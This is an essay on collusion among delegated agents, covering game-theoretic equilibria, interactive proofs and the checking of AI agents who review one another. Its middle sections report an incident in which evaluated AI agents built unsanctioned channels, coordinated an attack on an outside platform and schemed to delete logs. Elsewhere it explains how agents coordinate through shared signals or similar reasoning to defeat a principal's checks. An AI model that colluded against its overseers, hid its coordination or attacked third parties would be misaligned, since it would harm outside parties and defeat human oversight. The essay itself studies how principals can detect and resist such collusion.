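# Collusion among delegated agents: independent parties or one coordinated adversary?

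## What are delegated agents, and when do they collude?

A delegated agent is a person, firm or AI system that acts or reports on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Shareholders delegate to managers, voters delegate to officials, and software companies now delegate programming to groups of AI systems that review one another's code. Agents collude when they jointly depart from the conduct the principal intended, in a way that harms the principal or someone else.

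A client might hire a contractor to rewire a house and an inspector to check the wiring, because the client cannot judge it. If the inspector reports honestly, the certificate is informative and the contractor has a reason to do the job properly. If the two collude, the certificate is useless, and perhaps harmful, since without it the client might have kept asking questions.

Hiring more than one agent allows for checking, and it also gives a choice of proposals. Kleinberg and Kleinberg, in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), give the example of a regulator reviewing a merger. The companies choose which structure to propose, and the regulator may reasonably suspect that they passed over versions better for the market. With one proposer, the regulator can only set a bar and accept or refuse. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, in *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023), study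 what changes with several proposers, as when a grant agency asks many researchers for proposals and funds the best.

Competition then partly replaces regulation. Suppose researcher A has two projects, worth 9 and 6 to the agency, and would rather do the one worth 6. Researcher B has projects worth 8 and 5. If each knows what the other has, A must submit the 9 to win, because the 6 would lose to B's 8. If they can talk, they can agree that B will submit the 5 so that A wins with the 6, and that A will do the same for B next year. The agency still receives two proposals and picks the better one, but it gets a project worth 6 instead of 9.

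But agents can produce a poor result without colluding. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also constructed cases in which agents with no agreement end up proposing their worst solutions. The agents in these cases are unequal or have preferences tied to the principal's.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Suppose the contractor's fee for the wiring job is 100, which the client withholds if the inspector reports a fault. Sound work costs the contractor 60 and shoddy work 20. The inspector sees the wiring at no cost and earns 10, plus a bonus of 5 for reporting a genuine fault. The client can confirm a fault once someone points to it.

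| Contractor's work | Inspector's report | Contractor's payoff | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 40 | 10 |
| Shoddy | Fault | −20 | 15 |
| Shoddy | Pass | 80 | 10 |

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an agent, such as the contractor's 40 for sound work that passes. A strategy is a complete plan for whatever the agent might observe, such as the inspector's "report a fault if there is one, otherwise pass." A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. Sound work and honest reporting form a Nash equilibrium. A contractor who switched to shoddy work would fall from 40 to −20, and the inspector, with no fault to find, earns 10 either way. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at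 random among their strategies.

Shoddy work with a clean report is not an equilibrium, because the inspector would gain 5 by reporting the shoddy work. The contractor does sound work in every equilibrium of this game, since any chance of shoddy work makes honest reporting the inspector's best plan, so in theory the client is safe.

Nash's test considers only one agent at a time. A coalition is a subset of the agents who choose their actions jointly. The contractor and inspector form one when they agree that the contractor will do shoddy work, the inspector will file a clean report, and the contractor will pay the inspector 20. The contractor then gets 60 instead of 40, and the inspector gets 30 instead of 10. They might also use a correlated strategy, which ties the actions of several agents to a shared signal. For example, they could toss a coin before each house and cheat only on heads,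 so that the record looks plausible.

### Four assumptions about the agents

What the client can count on depends on which of four models fits the pair.

Independent agents make no agreements with each other. Each maximises its own payoff and takes the others' strategies as given. Nash assumed that "each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication with any of the ...", and he had in mind games such as poker, where the accepted ethics of fair play rule out partnerships. A principal who faces independent agents can rely on incentives that work on one agent at a time, and these can be very cheap. The inspector's bonus of 5 keeps the contractor honest, and a bonus of 1 would be enough.

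Self-interested agents who can make agreements want the same things as those who can't, but they can also sign a side contract, an agreement that excludes the principal and often involves payments. Together, the contractor and inspector earn 90 from the fraud and 50 from honest work, so the fraud gives them an extra 40 to share. If they keep to the deal, no bonus for finding faults will lead to sound work. A small bonus leaves the fraud in place, and once the bonus passes 100, the pair earns more by wiring the house badly and reporting the fault.

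The client can still rely on the inspector and contractor's mistrust of each other. An inspector who takes the 20 in advance can still report the fault and finish with 35, and a contractor who promises to pay afterwards can refuse. Nash noted that in cooperative game theory an umpire enforces the coalitions. People who defraud a client seldom have one, so they need a self-enforcing agreement, one that no member or subgroup gains by breaking. The theory of coalition-proofness defines that condition exactly. According to Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, collusion is easier where a few actors meet repeatedly and watch one another, and it lasts where they can detect and punish cheats.

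Agents on a team don't have this mistrust. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, define a team as a largest possible group of players who all receive the same payoff at every outcome of the game. Suppose the contractor and the inspector are two branches of one company, and both care only about the company's total. Both prefer 90 to 50, so neither needs a bribe or gains by betraying the other. They can also agree on a plan easily. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce what it will do while the rest follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The client can no longer set the two agents against each other, but can still appeal to their shared interest. If the company expects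 to pay more than 40 in damages for bad wiring, it will do the job properly.

A coordinated adversary does not respond even to that. This model treats all the suspect agents as one opponent that tries to harm the principal, so the fees in the table don't affect what they do. Such a pair would ruin the wiring even for −20. The client can rely only on limits to what the two are able to do and on checks that don't require trusting either of them, such as testing the circuits personally or bringing in a tester from outside the suspect group. Few contractors are like this, but the model is useful because a guarantee that holds whatever the suspect agents do together also holds if they are a greedy team or two honest strangers. The drawback is that the client gives up all the cheap protection that incentives might have provided.

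### Three routes to coordination

Agents with a common aim still have to coordinate their actions, and how well they do so depends on when they can communicate. Celli and Gatti show the difference with a game between a team and a single opponent, whose loss is the team's gain. The opponent picks one of several actions, a lookout on the team sees the pick, and the team wins only if every other member picks the same action. If the opponent is the principal, for example, the principal leaves one of two doors unguarded, the lookout sees which one, and two burglars succeed only if both go to that door.

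If the burglars can receive messages during the break-in, the lookout tells them which door is right and they always succeed. If they can agree only beforehand, they can choose a door by a private coin toss and both go to it, which succeeds half the time. If they have no contact, each must choose alone, and the best success rate they can guarantee is one in four. With ten doors instead of two, the three success rates become 1, 1/10 and 1/100.

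Isolation means that agents cannot exchange messages while they work. It therefore stops them from sharing what they observe during the task, but they can still coordinate using a random draw they shared beforehand. Celli and Gatti showed that a team's loss from being unable to communicate during play can grow without limit as games get larger. In the random games they generated, however, the loss was extremely small, so isolation may not always weaken a team much. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that a team whose members can communicate freely has exactly the same value as a single player would in a two-player game, so in a zero-sum game such a team is equivalent to one coordinated adversary.

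*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) gives two examples of agreement beforehand: secret partners at poker or in an auction, who share their winnings later, and bridge partners, who coordinate in much the same way but within the rules. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) objects that Nash equilibrium misses such agreements in team games, and replaces it with a model in which the members jointly choose a plan before play and each then carries out a part of it.

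A third route, similar reasoning, requires no contact. Two burglars who learned the trade from the same teacher may both think "left". If the principal chooses the door by tossing a coin, they succeed half the time, as often as if they had met and agreed. But a principal who knows the habit can stop them every time. Burglars who agree beforehand can prevent this by using a coin toss that the principal cannot see, which similar reasoning alone does not provide. Hammond, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems derived from one underlying model may reason about one another more easily; copies of a single model are the extreme case. Tacit collusion among firms is a little different because the firms watch and match each other's moves, which serve as messages.

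### What counts as collusion

Coordination alone does not amount to collusion, since bridge partners coordinate in the same way as poker cheats. Foxabbott et al. (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from three elements in common usage: a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at someone else's expense. They keep only the third, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents act in secret, and because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

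Their formal version compares two sets of strategies. The change from one to the other is weakly collusive if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and every colluder's payoff rises while every victim's falls. A weakly collusive change is strongly collusive if both sets of strategies are also Nash equilibria. The wiring fraud is weakly collusive because the contractor's payoff rises from 40 to 60 and the inspector's from 10 to 30, while the client's falls. It is not strongly collusive, because the inspector could still gain 5 by reporting.

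Whether agents are colluding depends on the baseline their conduct is compared with. If the baseline is the conduct their principal intended, the inspector's bribe is a departure from it, but a monitor's report of a hacking attempt is not. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes an AI system that tries to hack a data centre, a second system that catches it, and a human who shuts it down. If the hacker's plan is the baseline, the monitor and the human have joined forces against a victim. The post concludes that the word "collusion" expresses only the speaker's disapproval, much as Hammond, Chan and colleagues define collusion as undesirable cooperation. The post's conclusion concedes too much, because the principal's intent provides another standard. People can still disagree about what a principal ought to intend, which is a separate question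 from whether agents departed from what the principal did intend.

The definitions differ more on secrecy. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, require that agents coordinate secretly, depart from the designer's rules and benefit at others' expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses nearly the same wording but adds that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent. If the contractor and inspector make their deal in emails that the client could read but never opens, it is doubtful that either definition covers it, though Foxabbott et al. would still count it as collusion.

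In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation built unsanctioned channels to one another and used them to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the LessWrong post, many people called this collusion, although investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. One commenter replied that collusion is a secret agreement, and that agents who schemed to delete their logs obviously wanted secrecy. But secrecy is not sufficient for collusion either. Friends who plan a surprise party hide it from the guest, and nobody would call that collusion unless the party was unwelcome.

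The same incident is hard to classify with any test based on the agents' own gains. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that no agent was worse off and none was obviously better off, while the harm fell on an outside company. They also doubt that language models have consistent payoffs to compare. Such a test has the same problem with saboteurs who ruin a client's wiring for no reward, unless it counts the client's loss as their gain.

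One way around this is to measure the damage. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores every combination of the agents' choices by the objective the designer intended. A coalition of two or more agents is collusive if its choices lower that score by at least a chosen amount, Δ, from what normal operation would have produced, with the other agents' choices held at a baseline. The agents don't have to hide anything or profit from it. On its own, though, the measure also counts a contractor and an inspector who honestly overlook a fault as colluding, and it misses agents who plot but never act. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also read the agents' conversations.

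Under Rose and colleagues' definition, members collude when they communicate and each then takes an action that an outside party counts as harmful. The communication can go through intermediaries or consist of watching one another's past actions. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the harm, but showing this means rerunning the case without the communication, which is often impossible.

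Their definition excludes agents who arrive at the same harmful act without any contact. For example, if two inspectors from the same school have never met but share a habit that leads both to pass the same dangerous circuit, they have not colluded in this sense. The exclusion is fair if the aim is to assign blame. But the case is important to a client deciding whether a second inspection is worth paying for, because keeping the inspectors apart and forbidding side contracts would not prevent it.

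## What does a principal gain if its agents cannot coordinate?

A principal whose agents cannot coordinate can pay one agent to check another, and may get the right answer to a very hard question while doing almost no work itself. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A client has a graph, a set of points with edges joining some of them, and wants to know whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Nobody knows a fast method that works on every graph. Checking a proposed colouring is much easier, but it still requires going through every edge, and a large graph can have many.

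The client (the "verifier" in this literature) hires two agents ("provers"), a solver and a checker. The solver says whether a colouring exists and must send one if so. The client asks the checker whether the colouring is valid instead of reading it. A checker who objects must name a bad edge, and the client then looks up the colours at its two ends. The client does no other checking, so its work grows only with the length of a point's label, which is logarithmic in the number of points. For a million points, a label needs 20 binary digits.

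| Solver | Checker | Solver's pay | Checker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "not colourable" | Has nothing to check | $1 | $0 |
| Sends a colouring | Agrees | $2 | $1 |
| Sends a colouring | Names an edge that is bad | $0 | $2 |
| Sends a colouring | Names an edge that is fine | $2 | $0 |

The checker's $0 in the top row comes from Chen, McCauley and Singh's (2019) slides for a talk on the paper, which show a payment only to the solver in that case.

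A graph of four points, each joined to the other three, has no valid colouring with three colours, because at least two points must share a colour and an edge joins them.

If the graph has no valid colouring, independent agents will say so. Backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back, shows why. A checker who receives a false colouring earns $2 by naming a bad edge and $1 by agreeing, so it names the edge. The solver can foresee this, so it expects nothing from a false colouring and $1 from answering "not colourable". The client therefore gets the right answer for $1. If the graph did have a colouring, the solver would earn $2 by sending it, even if the checker lied, because a false objection costs only the checker money.

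A team maximises its members' total payment. It earns $1 for reporting "not colourable", $2 for a false colouring that the checker exposes, and $3 for a false colouring that the checker approves, so it sends a false colouring and approves it. It would also earn $3 for a valid colouring if one existed. The team therefore reports "colourable" whatever the graph, and the client learns nothing. In the version on the slides, an agent caught lying pays a $1 fine, but this makes no difference to the team because neither member exposes the other.

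Changing the amounts would not help either. The client sees only which row of the table has occurred, and on almost any graph a pair working together can produce every row. For example, they can send a bad colouring of a colourable graph and expose it. They will always produce whichever row pays the most in total, so a client whose agents work together has to change the check itself.

An adversary ignores the payments and gives whichever answer is false. On the four-point graph it makes the same moves as the team. On a colourable graph, the team tells the truth for $3, while the adversary says "not colourable" and accepts $1. The client cannot detect the lie, because the protocol does not check that answer and only the solver's wish for the extra dollar made it credible.

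### Promises of silence

If the solver and checker pass off a false colouring, the solver earns $2 and the checker $1. If they tell the truth, the solver earns $1 and the checker nothing, so both prefer the false colouring. Suppose the checker promises beforehand to approve whatever the solver submits. If nothing binds the checker, the promise is worthless, because the checker can earn $2 by exposing the false colouring, which leaves a solver who trusted the promise with nothing.

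A bribe that depends on the checker's silence must cover what the checker loses by not informing, so it must be at least $1. The solver will pay no more than $1, because lying earns it $2 and telling the truth would have earned it $1. The only possible bribe is therefore $1, which leaves the solver no better off than if it had been honest and the checker indifferent between taking the bribe and informing.

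A penalty works better for the solver and checker. Suppose the checker deposits $1.50 with a third party, who will give it to the solver if the checker informs. The checker then ends up with 50 cents if it informs and $1 if it stays silent, so it stays silent and the solver keeps the full $2.

Like the contractor's bribe to the inspector, both arrangements need someone to enforce them unless they are self-enforcing. The client can also make silence more expensive to buy by paying more for a genuine exposure. As with the inspector's bonus, there is a limit. If the client pays more than $3, the pair does best to stage an exposure.

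### Checking agents who ignore payments

A client facing an adversary needs a check that works whatever the agents want. Computer scientists have studied such checks since the 1980s as interactive proofs. The verifier can toss coins but must run in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to get the verifier to accept its claim. An honest prover must be able to get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the check makes the probability of either error as small as desired.

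Even a single untrusted prover can be useful. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, describe a method for checking a sum with too many terms to add up. In a toy version, the prover claims that x·y summed over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1 is 2, when the true total is 1.

The verifier asks for the sum as a linear formula in x alone. The true formula is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, not the claimed 2, so the prover has to make up another, such as 2x. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, which commits the prover to 2·7 = 14, where the true value is 7. It then asks for a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. The values of the true formula, 7y, add up to 7, so the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 14y. The verifier picks 5, which commits the prover to 70, and then computes the true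 value itself, 7·5 = 35.

The prover escapes detection only if one of the random numbers falls where its false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier draws from the whole numbers from 0 to 100, the chance of escape over both rounds is at most 2 in 101. With a hundred variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only a hundred rounds. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir built on this idea to show that one prover can convince a verifier of exactly the claims in PSPACE, which are the claims a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

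A second prover can help the verifier further, even if it conspires with the first. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) let two provers agree on a strategy in advance, then isolated them so that neither could see the other's exchanges with the verifier. They compared the provers to suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and then face unpredictable questions in separate rooms. They did not know whether two such provers could prove more than one. Babai and colleagues later showed that two can prove exactly the claims in NEXP, whose proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Some of these claims provably cannot be decided in polynomial time.

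The verifier gains by stopping the provers from adapting their answers. A single prover can fit each answer to the questions that came before, whereas a written proof cannot change as someone reads it. If the verifier could hold the provers to a fixed text, it could spot-check a proof far too long to read in full.

A verifier can test whether a prover's answers depend on what else it was asked. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one at random and puts only that question to a second prover. The second prover does not know what else the verifier asked, so its answers amount to a fixed list. Suppose there are 100 questions and the first prover departs from the list on one. The verifier has only a 1 in 100 chance of noticing, but after 1,000 repetitions the chance that the departures go undetected is about 1 in 23,000. The provers may talk between repetitions, provided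 they are isolated during each one.

Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, ran a test of this kind on the colouring problem. Their two provers shared a pair of number tables, and the colour of each point was the sum of its two entries modulo 3. Each prover had its own verifier, which named an edge and a table and asked for the entries at both ends. The verifiers could make two kinds of check, and a prover could not tell which one it faced. If they named the same edge but different tables, they could add the answers to check whether the ends had different colours. If they named the same table and edges that shared a point, they could check whether the provers gave the same entry for that point.

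The experimenters used the speed of light to keep the provers isolated. In one set-up the two stations stood 60 metres apart, a distance light takes 200 nanoseconds to cross, and each round finished within 192 nanoseconds. The graph had 588 points and 1,097 edges. About half a million rounds, which took roughly a second, brought the chance of successful cheating below e⁻¹⁰⁰. That bound covers provers who share ordinary information, but nobody had proved that it also holds for provers who share entangled quantum particles.

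Half a million rounds is a lot compared with the single edge the paying client looks up. The guarantee is also one-sided, because isolation lets a client stop a coordinated adversary from passing off a false claim but cannot make the adversary prove a true one. If the graph has a colouring and the provers choose to answer badly, the verifiers reject the claim and still do not know whether a colouring exists.

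The client can also break the agents' isolation by accident. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2018) illustrates this with a deliberately ridiculous protocol. The verifier gives one prover a secret random string, passes that prover's reply to a second prover, and then tests whether the second can name the secret. The provers can succeed every time without contacting each other, because the first can send the secret as its reply. A client makes the same mistake by asking an inspector, "The contractor says the kitchen circuit is the weak one. Do you agree?"

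The usual precaution is to fix all the questions in advance. Crépeau and Yang instead propose giving each prover its own verifier. These verifiers have no contact with each other, and a further verifier, who only reads the results, decides the verdict.

### Rivals and paid agents

In a refereed game, one prover argues that a claim is true, the other argues that it is false, and only one can win. For the colouring problem, the first prover sends a colouring and the second tries to name an edge whose endpoints share a colour, so whichever prover is right can win. The model assumes that one of the provers is honest. If they collude, the second prover can stay silent and the referee accepts an invalid colouring.

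Feige and Kilian showed that refereed games settle exactly the questions in EXP, those a computer can answer in exponential time (recounted in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015). Most researchers believe that EXP is smaller than NEXP, the class that a verifier can settle with two isolated provers on the same side. If so, two opposed provers are less useful to a verifier by this measure, probably because each side has a single prover who remembers the conversation and can adapt to it. Opposed provers who forget what they said earlier behave more like fixed texts, and a verifier can use them to settle everything in NEXP and more.

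Payment is useful because it gives the client a reason to believe a "no" answer. Azar and Micali introduced rational proofs in 2012, in which a single prover lies only if that increases its pay. These proofs cover PSPACE, the same class as unpaid proofs, but with simpler protocols. In 2015 Chen and colleagues extended rational proofs to several provers who agree on a plan, are then isolated, and care only about their total pay. These provers are a team in the sense used here, and the client can get the truth from them with the right check.

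If the provers say that a claim is false, the client pays each of them 1/2 and asks nothing more. If they say that it is true, the client interrogates them separately, as in an unpaid two-prover proof, and pays each of them 1 if they pass and −1 if they fail. When the claim is true, the team earns 2 in total by saying so and 1 by denying it. When the claim is false, the team has at most a 1/3 chance of passing, so it earns at most −2/3 on average by saying the claim is true, compared with 1 by saying it is false.

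A team that defeats the colouring protocol therefore tells the truth here. The colouring protocol relies only on the checker's willingness to inform on the solver, and a checker on the solver's team won't do that. Here, separate interrogation guards against false claims, and the payments also give the team a reason to admit that a claim is false. An adversary would still deny a true claim and take the 1/2.

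Even if a client can get the truth from an isolated team, non-cooperation makes a difference when questions are adaptive, meaning that each may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues handle such questions with three agents. A lead agent submits answers to the whole series of questions. The client picks one question at random and puts it to the other two agents under the payment rule just described. The lead earns 1 if its answer matches theirs and 0 otherwise.

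Suppose the client asks three questions, and the true answer to the first is yes. If the lead says yes, the client then asks two questions whose true answer is no. If the lead falsely says no, the client instead asks two different questions whose true answer is yes. Independent agents have no reason to lie. The two agents being questioned earn money only for the question they are asked, so they answer it truthfully. The lead then earns 1 for certain by answering the first question honestly, and 2/3 on average by lying.

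If the three share their pay, they earn more on average when the lead lies about the opening question. With honest answers, they collect 3 when the client picks the opening question and 2 when it picks a follow-up, which averages 7/3. If the lead lies, they collect 2 when the client picks the opening question and 3 otherwise, which averages 8/3. The lie loses them money on the opening question but steers the client towards questions that pay better. Independent agents don't do this, because none of them gains from what another earns later.

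| Agents | What they want | Questions the client can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One untrusted prover | Acceptance of their claim | PSPACE: solvable with polynomial memory |
| Directly opposed provers, one of them honest | Victory for their own side | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Isolated provers with a joint plan | Acceptance of their claim | NEXP: a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in exponential time |
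| Isolated team, paid | The highest total pay | Polynomial-time work plus NEXP questions fixed in advance |
| Independent agents, paid | The highest pay for themselves | The same, but each question may depend on earlier answers |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The entries for the two paid models assume a polynomial utility gap. This gap is how much the agents lose by misleading the client. With a constant gap, the loss stays above a fixed sum however large the problem gets, while with a polynomial gap it can shrink in proportion to, say, 1/n or 1/n² for a problem of size n. With an exponential gap, the loss can be as small as 1/2ⁿ, which no real agent would notice, and Chen and colleagues say such guarantees do not lead to meaningful protocols.

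Independent agents and teams are equally useful when the gap is constant or exponential. Independence seems to help only at the polynomial gap, where Chen and colleagues prove that independent agents can do everything a team can, but not that they can do strictly more. Independence therefore adds only modestly to what a client can settle in principle. Its clearer benefit is that protocols can be simpler and use fewer resources, as the colouring protocol does.

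Independent agents can also get stuck giving bad answers. Two agents questioned separately have to give matching answers, and if each expects the other to answer badly, neither may be able to do better alone. The result for independent agents therefore assumes that, in every part of the game, they settle on an equilibrium at least as good for each of them as any other. A team does this automatically, but independent agents may need some way to reach it. All these results also assume that the agents have unlimited computing power, so they show what a verifier could check if its agents knew the answer, not that real agents could find it.

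### Competition among proposers

Competition can help even when the principal cannot pay anyone and can only choose among proposals. In the earlier grant example, researcher A had to offer the 9 because researcher B could offer an 8. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove more generally that if the agents know one another's options, the principal gets at least the value of the second-best agent's best option, even if it knows nothing about the range of options beforehand.

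How much the principal gains depends on how evenly matched the agents are. Suppose three agents each have ten options, with values to the principal spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the principal then gets an option worth at most about 0.07 less than the best one any agent has. But if one agent has options worth 9 and 3 and no rival has anything above 2, that agent can offer the 3 and still win. The principal could refuse anything below 5, but only if it knows enough about the likely options to be confident that at least one will meet that minimum.

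Proposers who work as a team do not compete. They act like one agent who holds all the options and submits whichever it likes best, so the principal has to rely on a minimum standard. Kleinberg and Kleinberg showed that, with a single agent, a well-chosen standard secures at least half the expected value of the best option if the principal knows the odds of each option. An adversary, however, can submit nothing, or the worst option that meets the standard.

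The guarantee for competing agents rests on assumptions that exclude teams and adversaries. An agent whose proposal loses gets nothing, so the model excludes deals that give the loser a share of the winner's gains or a promise of next year's grant. The equilibrium rules out profitable changes by a single agent, but not by a group. An agent also never submits an option if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal and better for one of them, which excludes simple spite.

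The principal's problem is harder when agents don't know which solutions their rivals have. Evenly matched agents can then also propose the solutions that are worst for the principal without colluding, if what is good for the principal is bad for them. Each would rather have a small chance of winning with a project it strongly favors than a large chance with one it dislikes.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues get a better result by assuming that the agents' preferences are unrelated to the principal's. It is then an approximate equilibrium for every agent to submit the principal's favourite. The approximation is rough, though. With values between 0 and 1 and many agents, an agent might still gain up to about 0.39 by deviating, and the bound is looser when there are few agents.

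*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Several models, the agents, each generate candidate answers to a problem and submit one. Another model, the principal, ranks the submissions. An agent's reward combines its submission's rank with how often that answer appeared among its own candidates. Over repeated rounds, a program makes each agent more likely to submit answers that have earned high rewards.

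Zhu and colleagues assume that the agents are evenly matched and that their preferences are not negatively correlated with the principal's, which they say "rules out adversarial behavior". They prove that the principal does at least as well with several such agents as with one agent who has the same total number of candidates. They also prove that the principal can get the best candidate of all, but only if agents will accept less than their own best. With three agents, the upper bound on that sacrifice is about 1.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is large for a self-interested agent.

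In tests with three small open models, the method answered 34.8% of problems correctly on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 33.0% for the best alternative. It led by 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points on two sets of school-level word problems. Three copies of one model, differing only in how randomly they chose words, reached 34.4% on MATH, so the small gain does not seem to depend on using different models.

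Zhu and colleagues also checked their assumption that each agent's preferences correlate positively with the principal's. The average correlation was positive on every problem set, but for one agent on one set, about a third of the individual problems showed no positive correlation. The assumption can therefore fail on individual problems even when the models are only trying to solve a maths problem. The experiment could not test what happens when agents make deals, because the program updated each agent's choices separately and the agents never saw one another's submissions.

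## Which agreements among agents hold without enforcement?

Agents who can talk freely can agree on anything, but without enforcement each will keep to the agreement only while that pays. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) point out in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* that, to hold, such an agreement must at least be a Nash equilibrium, or some agent would break it alone. Even a Nash equilibrium may not hold, because several agents may gain by breaking it together.

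The strictest remedy is to rule out every such joint move. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates a definition he had introduced a year earlier. Let s be a list of strategies, one for each agent, and let M be any group of one or more agents. If M switches to other strategies tₘ while everyone else keeps to s, the result is (tₘ, s₋ₘ). Agent i's payoff is uᵢ. Then s is a strong Nash equilibrium if there is no group M and no tₘ such that

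uᵢ(tₘ, s₋ₘ) > uᵢ(s) for every i in M.

In words, no group can make all its members better off by switching while the others stay put. (Computer scientists also use a version limited to groups of at most k agents, under the name k-resilience.)

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this requirement is too strong. Two agents can each cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

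| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together. Since every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium. But an agreement to cooperate would not last, because each agent could break it and get 2 instead of 1. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that a joint deviation is no reason to reject mutual defection if the agents would not stick to it.

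An agreement that fails in a single play can hold when the game is repeated. Aumann was mainly interested in an endless series of plays, in which agents care about their long-run average payoff. An agent who defects gains 1 once, but the other can defect from then on, which holds the first agent's average to 0. The two can't both average more than 1, because no outcome gives them more than 2 in total. Mutual cooperation is therefore a strong equilibrium of the series. The contractor and inspector could use the same threat. An inspector who takes the bribe of 20 and reports the fault anyway gains 5 on that house but loses the bribes on every later house. A client who relies on their mistrust of each other should avoid pairing the same two people indefinitely.

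### Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

For a single play, Bernheim and colleagues keep the idea of joint deviations but count only those that would hold together. Their definition builds up from small games to large ones:

1. With one agent, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives that agent the highest possible payoff.
2. With n agents, assume that the definition already covers all games with fewer. Pick any group M short of the whole, and fix the strategies of everyone outside it. This leaves a smaller game among the members of M. The list s is self-enforcing if, for every such M, the members' part of it, sₘ, is coalition-proof in that smaller game.
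3. The list s is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and there is no other self-enforcing list t with uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s) for every agent i.

With two agents, the second step requires each agent's strategy to be the best response to the other's, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. The third step discards any Nash equilibrium if both agents prefer another one. Mutual defection passes because there is no other Nash equilibrium.

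Moreno and Wooders prove that the definition is equivalent to a simpler one. A list is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the deviating group has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits everyone in the smaller group.

The solver and checker in the colouring protocol are in much the same position as the prisoners. Both would gain if the solver lied and the checker kept quiet, so honesty is not a strong equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, because the checker would gain even more by breaking the agreement and exposing the lie. The client can therefore let the two talk freely, provided they can't make binding agreements.

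### Three-player matching pennies

That protection depends on one agent being tempted to betray the other. In three-player matching pennies, Moreno and Wooders' main example, there is no such temptation because players 1 and 2 always win or lose together. The game adds payoffs to the burglars' problem with two doors, and player 3 can stand for the principal. All three choose heads or tails simultaneously. If all three match, the two agents win 1 each and the principal loses 2. Otherwise the agents lose 1 each and the principal wins 2.

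| Principal | Agents | Agents' chance of winning | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Both heads (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | +2 |
| Tails | Both switch to tails | 1 | −2 |
| Fair coin | A separate fair coin each (Nash equilibrium) | 1/4 | +1 |
| Fair coin | Both on the same face | 1/2 | 0 |

The only other Nash equilibrium is the first row with heads and tails exchanged. In the first row, neither agent can gain by switching to tails alone, because the two would no longer match. If both switch, they are certain to win, and the principal's payoff falls from +2 to −2. Neither agent will then betray the other, because each already has the highest payoff in the game.

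The principal does better by tossing a fair coin, but still can't be sure of the +1. If the agents also toss separate coins, they average −1/2 each, and they can raise this to 0 by both playing heads. This deviation is self-enforcing too, because an agent who then switched to tails would be certain to lose. The pair can therefore gain by a self-enforcing deviation from each of the three Nash equilibria, so the game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

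### Agreements that use a shared signal

The natural plan is for the two agents to follow the same coin toss. No combination of separate strategies can produce the resulting distribution of outcomes. If all three players toss their own coins, each of the eight outcomes has probability 1/8. If the two agents share a coin and the third player tosses another, the four outcomes in which the agents match have probability 1/4 each, and the other four never happen.

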